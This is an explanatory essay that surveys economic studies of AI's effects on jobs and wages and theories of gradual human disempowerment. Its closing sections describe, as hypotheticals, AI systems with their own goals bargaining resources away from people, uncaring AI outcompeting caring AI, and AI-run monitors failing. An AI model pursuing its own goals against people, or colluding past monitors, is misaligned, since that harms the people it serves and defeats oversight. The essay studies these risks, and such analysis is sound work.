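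Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. This comparison is useful because it is based on firms' actual use of AI rather than on which occupations AI might affect. But growing firms may be more likely both to buy AI and to hire, which would hide any jobs that AI had replaced.

Surveys of employers' expectations are mixed. Banque de France (2026) found that euro-area manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. Genre and Parpais, using the same bank's survey of some 7,000 French firms, report that firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Both could be true if the heavy users are expanding for other reasons. The French finance ministry's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG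 Trésor, 2026) concludes that nobody can yet determine the total effect, because firms' use of AI is recent and still modest.

Canada is the main counterexample. In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was behind the country's fall in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). This doesn't rule out some effect from AI, since hiring could have fallen across all jobs for other reasons and slightly further in exposed jobs because of AI, as may have happened in France.

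Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. They could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more difficulty finding work in highly exposed jobs, while the rate at which workers lose or leave those jobs has stayed close to the rate in other jobs. But it measured this change from 2019, and ChatGPT, released in November 2022, cannot have caused the part that happened before then.

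*Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026), a press release from Örebro University in Sweden on its researchers' study, attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. Within AI-related fields, however, it reports that young people are finding it harder to get work while employment of older workers is rising. This fits most of the evidence above. AI may so far have affected who gets jobs more than how many jobs there are.

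### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Companies sometimes announce that they are laying people off because of AI, and one could try to measure replacement by adding up those layoffs. The total should be compared with job losses overall. American employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, so if companies blamed AI for, say, 5,000 layoffs a month, those would be about one in 300.

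Such a tally also has no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the same people would have lost their jobs anyway. It records what employers said, and an employer may prefer telling investors that it is adopting AI to telling them that its sales are poor. DG Trésor warns that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies that have other causes, though it finds that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, where exposure to AI is highest.

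A count of the layoffs that companies blame on AI could also be too low. A company that expects bad publicity can call its layoffs a restructuring. More importantly, a company that stops recruiting juniors lays nobody off, and most of the hiring studies suggest that the change is happening in junior hiring. AI could therefore have replaced many people even if the count is low, and the count is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number replaced.

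### What these studies can say about more capable systems

The critics' second premise is that competition will make others replace people with AI. There is some evidence of this among beginners in exposed jobs, and very little among experienced workers. Total employment in the ADP sample rose over three and a half years of rapid improvement in AI, which a defender of the race could find reassuring, though there are good reasons not to extend the trend to AGI.

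Experienced workers may be safe only from the systems that firms have used so far. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while older people's employment grew faster in occupations that rely on what people learn through practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for textbook knowledge and complements knowledge gained through practice. If later systems also learn from practice, for example in simulated workplaces like those of Mechanize, experienced workers could lose this protection.

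Employment also doesn't have to fall gradually as AI improves. Like the lawyers in the ten-task example, workers may gain from AI until it takes over their last task. Employment data from before that point would look encouraging, and firms that have adopted AI only modestly may not be near that point.

Nearly all of these studies compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, using the less exposed group to estimate what would have happened without it. A system that could do most economically valuable work would leave few occupations in that group. If AI reduced employment equally in all occupations, the comparison would show no effect. Researchers would then have to rely on national totals, where it is much harder to distinguish the effects of AI from those of a recession.

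As earlier technologies spread, people kept finding work at rising real wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this to the generality of human ability, which let people do other work when machines took over one kind. AGI would have much of that generality too, so the past is less reassuring about AGI than it was about machines such as tractors. People could still have work if it were profitable to employ them alongside the machines.

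## Whether people would still have paid work if machines could do all of it

In the best-known economic models of a world with AGI, people can still find paid work. Wages differ between the models, but in most of them nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the machines.

### Why anyone would hire the worse doctor

The usual reason for expecting people to keep working is comparative advantage. David Ricardo used the idea two centuries ago to explain why two countries gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. A machine that is better than people at every job still cannot do two jobs at once, so it may be profitable to leave one of them to a person.

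The economics writer Noah Smith applies this to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay on his blog Noahpinion that he republished with clarifications in 2026. In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce either $1,000 worth of medical appointments or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour. A human doctor produces only $200 worth of appointments in an hour. Suppose she could also do $50 worth of engineering. If no more compute is available, the best arrangement is to use it for engineering while she sees patients, which produces $2,200 an hour. The reverse would produce $1,050. The compute could do her hour's work in 12 minutes, but it could produce $400 worth of engineering in that time, so it makes sense to hire her at any wage up to $200 an hour.

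All of this depends on machine time being scarce. If developers build so many machines that an hour on one costs $10, the same 12 minutes cost $2, and nobody will pay the doctor more than $2 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, and the economy still produces more if she works, but she can't live on the pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns. It doesn't keep people out of poverty now, either. The same essay notes that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet.

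In response to the objection that compute will become very cheap, Smith argues that abundant AI would make society richer and that people would then find ever more valuable uses for machine time, so its price would keep rising. He concedes that his argument needs some limit on AI that doesn't apply to people. Compute could be that limit, since people can work without chips, but energy and land could not, because people need them too and data centre owners might outbid everyone else for them. In his Noahpinion essay, Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of either.

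### Restrepo's economy after AGI

It is hard to tell from an example with two jobs and one doctor whether machine time would keep its value. Restrepo (2025) models a whole economy after AGI in *We Won't be Missed*. He is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

The model assumes that developers build AGI and that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo defines AGI as the ability to do every kind of economically valuable work with some finite amount of compute, though for some work that amount might be so large that nobody would use AGI for it.

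Restrepo's definition is stronger than OpenAI's. It includes physical work, since computers can control machinery, and work that seems to need a human touch. He argues that enough compute could make up for whatever a machine lacks, and asks whether someone would really insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless team of superhuman ones who knew them perfectly.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. If its supply stopped growing, its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists, though he says nobody can know in advance where the boundary lies.

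In the long run, machines do all the bottleneck work. Suppose that machines generated all the electricity and people did all the repairs to the grid. As compute grew, the machines could generate more electricity, but the number of repairs would stay the same because the number of people does. Extra electricity would become nearly useless and an extra repair extremely valuable, so at some point it would be worth moving some of the machines to repairs. People might still do repairs, but the price of a repair would then depend on the cost of having a machine do it.

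Restrepo argues that this is consistent with Ricardo's principle, even though the machines no longer specialise, because Ricardo's example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative prices. In Smith's example, a large enough supply of machines would do both the engineering and the medicine, and the doctor would earn whatever it cost to replace her with a machine.

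Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, people and compute no longer multiply each other's output. They simply add up. In the simplest case, output approaches

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the total amount of compute, H is all human work measured by the compute needed to copy it, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Hiring someone whose work would take 5 units of compute to copy frees those 5 units for other uses, so the person earns 5A. People whose supplementary work nobody has automated earn less than the cost of copying it. If they earned more, someone would automate it.

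The table shows what happens as compute grows, if A is 1 and human work is worth 100 units of compute.

| Compute (Q) | Output | Labour income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% |

Workers earn the same in the last row as in the first. All the growth goes to the owners of compute, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

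This outcome may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21, a figure from 2023. Eight billion brains would perform roughly 10^25 to 10^28, thousands or even millions of times as many as the computers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, mistakenly gives 10^18 as the figure for all human brains combined, which would mean that computers had already overtaken them. But brain estimates are only a rough guide to H, because a good algorithm might do a person's job with far less computation than the person's brain performs.

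The supply of compute might also stop growing so quickly. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, point out that the performance of ordinary processors per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Chips for AI kept improving for longer, and better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train language models about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Still, they cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper than machines for decades even if the machines' costs halved every year. If they are right, the wage levels in Restrepo's limit matter less for people now working than what happens before the economy reaches that limit.

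### Higher pay and a vanishing share

Restrepo proves that, in his model, total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were before it. Suppose workers earned 60 in total before AGI. If 1% of them moved to a zone without AGI and used the old methods, they would produce 0.6. In a competitive market people earn what they add to output, so if those workers had been earning less than 0.6 in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But output in a competitive market is already as high as the available people and compute allow. The 1% must therefore have been earning at least 0.6, and the whole workforce at least 60.

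With the figures in the table, workers would earn 100 instead of 60, so average pay would be two thirds higher than before AGI. But labour's share would still fall to 1% and keep falling.

But the proof starts from an economy with no compute at all. Workers today already earn more because they use computers, and the proof doesn't rule out that they would lose some of those gains. This is why Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers much less certain than Restrepo does. They accept that going from no automation to full automation raises wages, but the world is now somewhere in between. The proof also assumes that compute and people are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that workers in an AGI-free zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy. He replies that the total of wages and returns to land would still rise, but workers who own no land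 could be worse off.

Past experience is more encouraging. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) show that wages are highest at a certain labour share, and they estimate that all twelve of the industrialised countries they studied are above it. More automation should therefore raise wages in those countries even as it reduces labour's share. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to this process. But the wage-maximising share is well above zero, and once labour's share fell below it, further falls would reduce wages.

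Wages could also keep rising if AI did scientific research. When Restrepo adds this to his model, better technology multiplies everything in the formula, so wages rise with it even though labour's share still vanishes. This gives some support to Smith's claim that machine time would become ever more valuable. In Restrepo's model without scientific progress, the value of a unit of compute settles at A, however rich society becomes.

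Even if average pay rises, some people will be worse off. If compute limits automation, machines take over gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If algorithms are the limit, firms can automate a task as soon as somebody works out how. Restrepo finds that in this case wages jump up and down, and always drop when a machine takes over the last task that people with a given skill could do. Until then, those people may earn a large premium because their work is the last obstacle to automating something important.

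### How wages could collapse early

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) covers the period that Restrepo's proof leaves out. In its model, production requires many small tasks that differ in how much compute they take. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one adds little without more of the others.

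The following figures come from their formula for an economy with ten times as much machinery as labour and strongly complementary tasks. Wages and output both start at 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

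At first, automation is very good for workers. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and each hour of human work becomes more valuable because there is so much machine output to go with it. But displaced workers have to crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and wages peak when machines can do about 82% of them. By the time machines can do 91% of the tasks, there isn't enough human-only work left for everyone. Some people have to work on the same tasks as the machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns, about 85% below the peak, even though 9% of the tasks still require a person.

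Wages end up exactly where they were with no automation. This satisfies Restrepo's guarantee, but the guarantee offers little to anyone used to the wages in the middle of the table.

More machinery would delay the collapse, because people stay scarce for longer when there are more machines per person. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. They simulate four versions of it:

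| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They keep rising, roughly in line with 2% growth |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with some always left for people | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

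The dates depend on the numbers chosen for the simulations and are not forecasts. The simulations do show that workers can do badly without mass unemployment, since everyone in the model has a job throughout. Whether the collapse is temporary or permanent depends on whether there are always a few tasks that machines can't do.

Scarce materials worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Labor stops being scarce after about 25 years, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. Thompson and colleagues similarly suggest that rare earths could limit growth even with AGI. Automating research has the opposite effect, as in Restrepo's model, and can make wages rise rapidly again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects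 but do not model them together.

They also calculate what would happen if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government would start doing this in year 14, and wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually almost all of what it could have produced. Workers would be better off with full automation if they could count on getting a modest share of the extra output.

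### A model in which some workers keep their jobs and others don't

The October 2026 model by Imas and colleagues reaches a different result because it is about firms instead of tasks. Their illustrative economy has twelve specialists in coding or writing, and two coordinators who are bad at both but help teams work together. People in this model can also refuse to work if the pay is too low, whereas in the other two everyone accepts the market wage.

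When AI is about as capable as the average person, all fourteen people in the model keep their jobs, but their wages fall, much as in the other models. Measured in multiples of the cost of running one copy of the AI, the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. When AI is better than every person at both tasks and at coordination, a single giant AI firm takes over the large market and the coordinators become unemployed, while the specialists still find work in a small niche market. Managing others had looked like the safer skill until then, because coordinators earned more than specialists when AI was superhuman at the tasks but still poor at coordination.

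The specialists keep their jobs partly because they will work for a quarter of what an AI copy costs. When Imas and colleagues raise the lowest pay they will accept to the full cost of a copy, a small improvement in AI coordination cuts the number of employed specialists from twelve to zero at once. They also look only at the point where AI first becomes superintelligent, not at what happens if it keeps improving. The model is a good reason to doubt that everyone's prospects would move together, though it gives only weak support for expecting specialists to be fine.

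### Things people want from a person

All of these models would be too pessimistic if people kept spending a large part of their income on things that only other people can supply. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom no amount of compute would replace, for the same reason that people still watch humans play professional chess. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas forecasts that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, spending and jobs across the economy will move to a "relational sector" in which the human being is part of what the customer is buying.

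Some experimental evidence supports this. Imas and a colleague found that people would pay about twice as much for an identical good when they learned that some others could not buy it. According to Fortune (2026), this premium was much smaller when AI had helped to make the product, because people saw AI-made goods as easy to copy. Albrecht (2026) reports in *You are not a horse* that exclusivity added 44% to the value of human-made artworks and 21% to that of AI-generated ones. Art is a favourable case, though, since few people would pay extra for a tax return because a person had filled it in.

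Albrecht also notes that as manufacturing made goods cheaper, Americans spent the savings on services, which pay a larger share of their revenue to workers. He cites research attributing over three quarters of such shifts to people getting richer rather than to changes in prices. If AI makes people richer, they might again buy more services from other people.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell notes that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model of sufficiently advanced automation, and he thinks a taste for human-made things probably couldn't prevent this. Albrecht summarises his reasons. AI would keep inventing new products to compete with the human ones, much as Coca-Cola's original drink fell from half of the American soda market to less than a fifth as other drinks appeared. People who spend an evening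 at a concert also give up whatever entertainment AI could offer them that evening. Other scarce things, such as beachfront land, would compete for the same money, and investment in machines could absorb a growing part of all spending.

Albrecht calculates that if AI takes over 85% of the economy completely, and people earn 30% of what customers spend on the remaining 15%, labour's share is still 4.5%. This is a sensible reply to predictions that paid work will disappear, but the 15% is an assumption, and Trammell argues that it would keep shrinking. If labour's share is 60% now, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold for a 4.5% share to match workers' total earnings today. The money might also go to relatively few people, since millions of fans can watch the same few athletes.

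Checking the machines' work might also remain a human job, as Catalini and colleagues expect, because verification takes human time and its cost should fall much more slowly than the cost of automation. But they also warn that experts who record their knowledge for a company's AI systems are helping to train their own replacements. Under Restrepo's definition of AGI, compute can do the verification too. The disagreement is therefore about whether that kind of AGI is possible, and whether customers and courts would accept its verification.

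### Horses, and what people can do that horses can't

The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, recount that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph took over some of their work. After the car and the tractor arrived, the number fell to three million by 1960. Someone looking at the figures in 1900 could have concluded that new technology always created more work for horses. The comparison is a fair warning against relying on two centuries of rising wages to predict the future of human work.

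Albrecht objects that horses had basically one job. When tractors made farming cheaper, nobody spent the savings on some other service that horses provided, whereas people can move into thousands of occupations. Demand for human labour would reach zero only if no product involved a person at any stage of its making. That is true, but demand for horses never reached zero either, since they could still pull things and people still keep them for pleasure. Most of them disappeared because their work was no longer worth the land and care they needed. Similarly, the doctor on $2 an hour would still have work, but it would not pay enough to live on.

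A better answer, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out, is that people who own capital don't need to sell labour to have an income. Suppose Restrepo's economy has 100 workers, each earning 1 in wages, and compute has reached 10,000. If they own the compute equally, each has an income of 101. Someone who owns none of it has an income of 1. Whether a person loses from the race to AGI would then depend far more on what they own than on whether they keep their job.

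Most people currently own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite estimates that the poorest half of the population typically holds about 5% of a country's wealth, and that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's in 2014. They suggest a "robot dividend" modelled on Alaska's oil fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 that year. Restrepo mentions a universal income or treating compute as a public resource. These models can't be used to decide who ought to own the compute, which is a question of justice.

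Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people, unlike horses, can vote for such a dividend and can revolt if they don't get it. Thompson and colleagues worry, however, that the owners of AGI could become so powerful politically that workers wouldn't even receive what their labour was worth. A strike would be little help by then. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workforce stopped working, but in the last row of his economy's table, output would fall by about 1% if every worker stopped.

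## Replacing people in decisions, and the loss of influence that may follow

Even if machines did most of the work, people could still vote, sit on juries and company boards, and approve or reject what the machines proposed. The critics' third premise is that machines will take over these decisions too. Some researchers go further and argue that institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

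### From advice to delegation

An AI system gives advice when it makes a recommendation and a person then judges the matter, even if that person nearly always agrees. If nobody judges the matter, the organisation has delegated the decision, which it can do in several ways:

- **Within limits.** The system decides routine cases, such as loans under $10,000, and passes the rest to a person.
- **Unless someone objects.** A decision takes effect after, say, 24 hours if nobody stops it.
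- **Behind a signature.** A person approves every decision but has no real chance to assess it.
- **In full.** The system decides every case, and nobody routinely reviews the results.

When a person signs off on an AI's recommendation, it is hard to tell whether the AI advised them or effectively made the decision, because the paperwork is the same either way. A reasonable test is whether the person would stop a bad recommendation. To do so, they need enough information to notice the mistake, enough time to think about it, and a job in which it is safe to refuse.

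How often a loan officer overrules software is a poor measure of the officer's independence. Suppose the software is wrong about 50 of the 1,000 applications an officer handles each month. An officer who overruled 50 recommendations at random would catch only two or three of the errors and reverse about 47 good decisions, leaving the bank with roughly 95 mistakes instead of 50. Another officer might overrule only 20 recommendations and be right every time. The bank would learn more by slipping some deliberately bad recommendations into the queue and counting how many the officer stops. If the officer stops none, the software has replaced the officer in substance. The bank may have caused this itself, for example by blaming officers for loans that go bad after they overrule the software but not for bad loans that the software recommended.

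A judge who always agrees with software that recommends bail decisions may still be making those decisions. If the judge hears the defendant and reaches a view before looking at the recommendation, agreement only means that both reached the same answer. The judge's written reasons let a higher court check whether the judge made the decision. But if the software also drafts the reasons, they are no longer evidence that the judge did.

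Company directors relied on papers written by other people long before AI. If an AI system chooses the options for a takeover, forecasts the results and writes the papers, the directors can vote freely, but only among the options it selected. They can still take back the decision by replacing the system, though that power is less useful if nobody left at the company could run the business without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about whole societies. People may keep formal authority after losing real influence, but depending on machines doesn't always disempower them, and the loss is permanent only if they have no realistic way to reverse it.

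Advice can also turn into delegation without anyone choosing it. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that only talks gains the power to act as its user stops checking what it says, and its own earlier answers affect how fast that happens. A pre-launch test showing that no single answer can do much harm would not detect this. Still, checking less is sometimes wise, as when a doctor has earned a patient's trust. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) therefore separates deference from what it calls situational disempowerment, in which people may have a distorted picture of reality or act against their own values. A loan officer who stops checking nearly perfect software may be deferring sensibly, though the software now makes the decision.

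### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many such changes could add up to a permanent loss of human control, even without a rebellion by AI systems or a sudden jump in their capabilities.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts with why institutions serve people now. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than most of us realise, because we have never seen institutions that could do without people. American consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and they can spend that much mainly because they work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Ideologies need living believers, so those that ruined their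 communities tended to die out.

Being needed has often not been enough to protect people, though. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved and still abused them. Many of today's protections came from laws and political movements, so dependence can't fully explain why institutions treat people well.

The next step in the argument is that better and cheaper machines will remove the need for people. A government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies, and automated security forces would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture could also come to depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and models from other companies now adopt the same personality with little prompting. The harm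 was small, but machines helped to pass on a piece of culture.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios that include this step for taking uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. People might also resist along the way, as unions and voters have resisted other changes.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition will put those who resist at a disadvantage. A firm that insists on human oversight will be slower than its rivals, and a state that relies on human officers may fear losing a war. People will also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, so human workers will become a worse alternative before the machines arrive. *Who's in Charge?* adds an intermediate stage in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. These teams may succeed in the market even if their work reflects human values less well.

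Competition is stronger in some areas than in others. A court that keeps human judges doesn't lose its cases to a faster court, and a law requiring a person to approve every dismissal would bind all employers in the country. Rivalry between states is harder to deal with because nobody can impose such a rule on all of them.

Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, questions whether people lose influence by handing over decisions. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, could increase their effective control. A tenant who can't follow a 60-page lease would have more influence over the landlord with a loyal AI system to read it and negotiate. Similar systems could read every bill before parliament for each voter. This is a good reason not to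 treat all delegation as disempowerment. But the landlord could pay for a more capable negotiator, and a large company could run thousands of copies with a single aim while its tenants' representatives were still trying to agree.

The last step in the argument is that losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make each other worse. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. An attempt to fix one problem can also create another. For example, if the state taxes AI to support people, they become dependent on it just as it stops relying on them.

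These connections could equally work in people's favour, since voters with savings can use their votes to protect their savings and their savings to fund campaigns. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe the connections as "agnostic to human values". If that is right, the connections would amplify a loss of influence once it began, but they are no reason to expect one, because whether it begins depends on the earlier steps.

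Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In the extreme one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to get necessities. Matthew Barnett, commenting when Kulveit announced the paper online, argued that a peaceful decline in relative power could be a good thing. The aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret it. But the aristocrats' power went to other people, and their descendants can vote like everyone else. (Whether rule by machines would be legitimate even if it went well is a separate question, for political philosophy.)

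### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Every government so far has needed its people, but some have needed them less than others. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare countries in a future with AGI to rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens.

Drago and Laine argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. Oil weakens the financial reason, since a ruler can sell oil without educating anyone. AGI would weaken it further, because AGI could also run the army and the civil service, and unlike oil it would never run out. They accept that parents may always want human teachers, but they expect governments to lose the incentive to fund schools.

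Drago and Laine's examples show that oil states can turn out very differently. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in its oil fund. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine draw on research by Eibl and Hertog, who find that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would help after AGI, because surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless.

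Wider research supports part of the comparison. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Some evidence also supports the mechanism that Drago and Laine describe. In a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers, thinking of public money as their taxes made people monitor officials more closely, but thinking of it as a windfall did not.

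The evidence on democracies is much more encouraging. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Autocracies that depended more on resources were less likely to become democratic, but dependence had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. They suggest that established institutions let citizens keep control of the money when it arrives. According to Ross, some other studies find that oil stabilises democracies, and a few find that it endangers those that are poor or have weak institutions. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, say there is still no consensus that the curse exists, although they too see substantial evidence that oil props up authoritarian rule. In *Ballots over Barrels*, they find that Guyana's enormous oil discovery has not transformed its politics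 in the way the theory predicts.

Who collects the money also seems to matter. Between 1960 and 1979, states with oil were as likely to become democratic as states without it, but after 1979, states without oil were almost three times as likely to. Ross argues that this is because governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, so money that had gone to foreign companies went to rulers instead. If the same holds for AI, a ruler who owns the data centres is more dangerous than one who only taxes them.

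This evidence makes it plausible that AGI would help dictatorships last. It gives much less support to the fear that democracies would stop serving their citizens, but it can't rule that out. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still depends on other sources for the remaining 70%, and on Norwegians to run its ministries. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of state revenue that comes from taxes on companies. In 2022 this averaged 11.5% across the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

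### Mohseni's model of bargaining with AI

The rulers in the oil comparison are human, but Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, considers what would happen if AI systems acted as though they had goals of their own. Many people hope that humans and AI would need each other and so form what biologists call a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni asks whether it would last as AI became far more capable.

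In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People use their share to live, and AI uses its share to pursue its goals. AI also makes the resources people use more productive. If it makes them five times as productive, people need only a fifth of the resources to live as well as they did before AI.

An AI that doesn't care about people will give them resources only in exchange for something, such as labour or working infrastructure. The most it will give depends on its independence, θ (theta), the fraction of its output it could produce without people. If it could produce half its output alone, it would rather work alone than give up more than half of the resources. In general, the largest share it will give is 1 − θ. The table assumes a tenth of the resources is enough to keep human workers and institutions going.

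| AI's independence (θ) | Most it will leave to people | What that is worth to people (before AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 75% | 25% | 1.25 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

Once the AI could produce 80% of its output alone, it would accept no deal that left people better off than before. This holds however capable the AI is, because greater capability raises its output with and without people in the same proportion.

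People may also get much less than the maximum. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. For people, this could be less than they had before AI, because an AI that had stopped cooperating might still outbid them for land and energy. If the AI had nearly all the bargaining power and people had little to fall back on, it would give them just enough to keep useful people working. In this example, that is a tenth of the resources, which makes people half as well off as before, even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

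People also have leverage if they can damage the AI, for instance by shutting down data centres. Suppose the AI is 90% independent, but people could destroy 15% of its potential output. To avoid a conflict, it would then leave them up to 25% of the resources. But the same damage matters less to an AI that produces more, so this leverage also shrinks unless people's power to do damage grows as fast as the AI's output.

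Competition among AI systems helps people, because rival systems that want to work with them bid up the human share, though none will offer more than 1 − θ. Competition among people lowers that share. If an AI can get the same work from several groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. A few people who control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, might do very well while everyone else loses out. Even if people always add something to production, like the doctor whose work was worth $2 an hour, comparative advantage doesn't solve this problem unless what they add is worth more than the share they need.

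An AI that cared about people would leave them resources without needing anything in return. Mohseni represents its care as a weight from 0 to 1 on human welfare, with the rest on its own goals. With the fivefold gain in human productivity, a fully independent AI that had all the bargaining power and a capability of 10 would need a weight of at least 0.84 to leave people as well off as before. At a capability of 100, it would need at least 0.98. The exact numbers depend on the units, but if nothing else changes, the required weight keeps approaching 1 as capability grows. If resources in human hands also became ten times as productive while capability rose from 10 to 100, the required weight would stay at 0.84. Near-perfect care is therefore necessary only if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing faster than people's.

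Caring AI systems might not stay in the majority. Suppose they leave 20% of their resources to people, while uncaring systems keep everything and can use the extra to make more copies of themselves. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and confiscate 30% of their resources, the average penalty is 15%, so uncaring systems still keep more than caring ones and spread. If monitors catch 80%, the average penalty is 24% and the uncaring systems die out. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, some of them will be uncaring. In this example, uncaring systems would take over if they made up more than about 17% of the population.

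Mohseni assumes rather than derives that more capable AI would be more independent, stronger in bargaining and harder to hurt. Given those assumptions, it is not surprising that people end up relying on the AI's goodwill. The model is more useful for showing that competition among AI systems would not substitute for that goodwill. Mohseni also accepts that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. If AI systems remain tools with no goals of their own, people would be bargaining with those who control the AI, and the outcome would depend on how much the controllers care about everyone else.

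### Could everyone live like a pensioner?

People can keep their influence after they stop being productive. Pensioners, for example, still vote, own homes and shares, and have a legal right to their pensions, and politicians take care not to offend them. Voting and property rights do not depend on having a job, so perhaps everyone could retire and keep both. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, argues that people could live on income from what they own as long as AI systems accepted the same laws.

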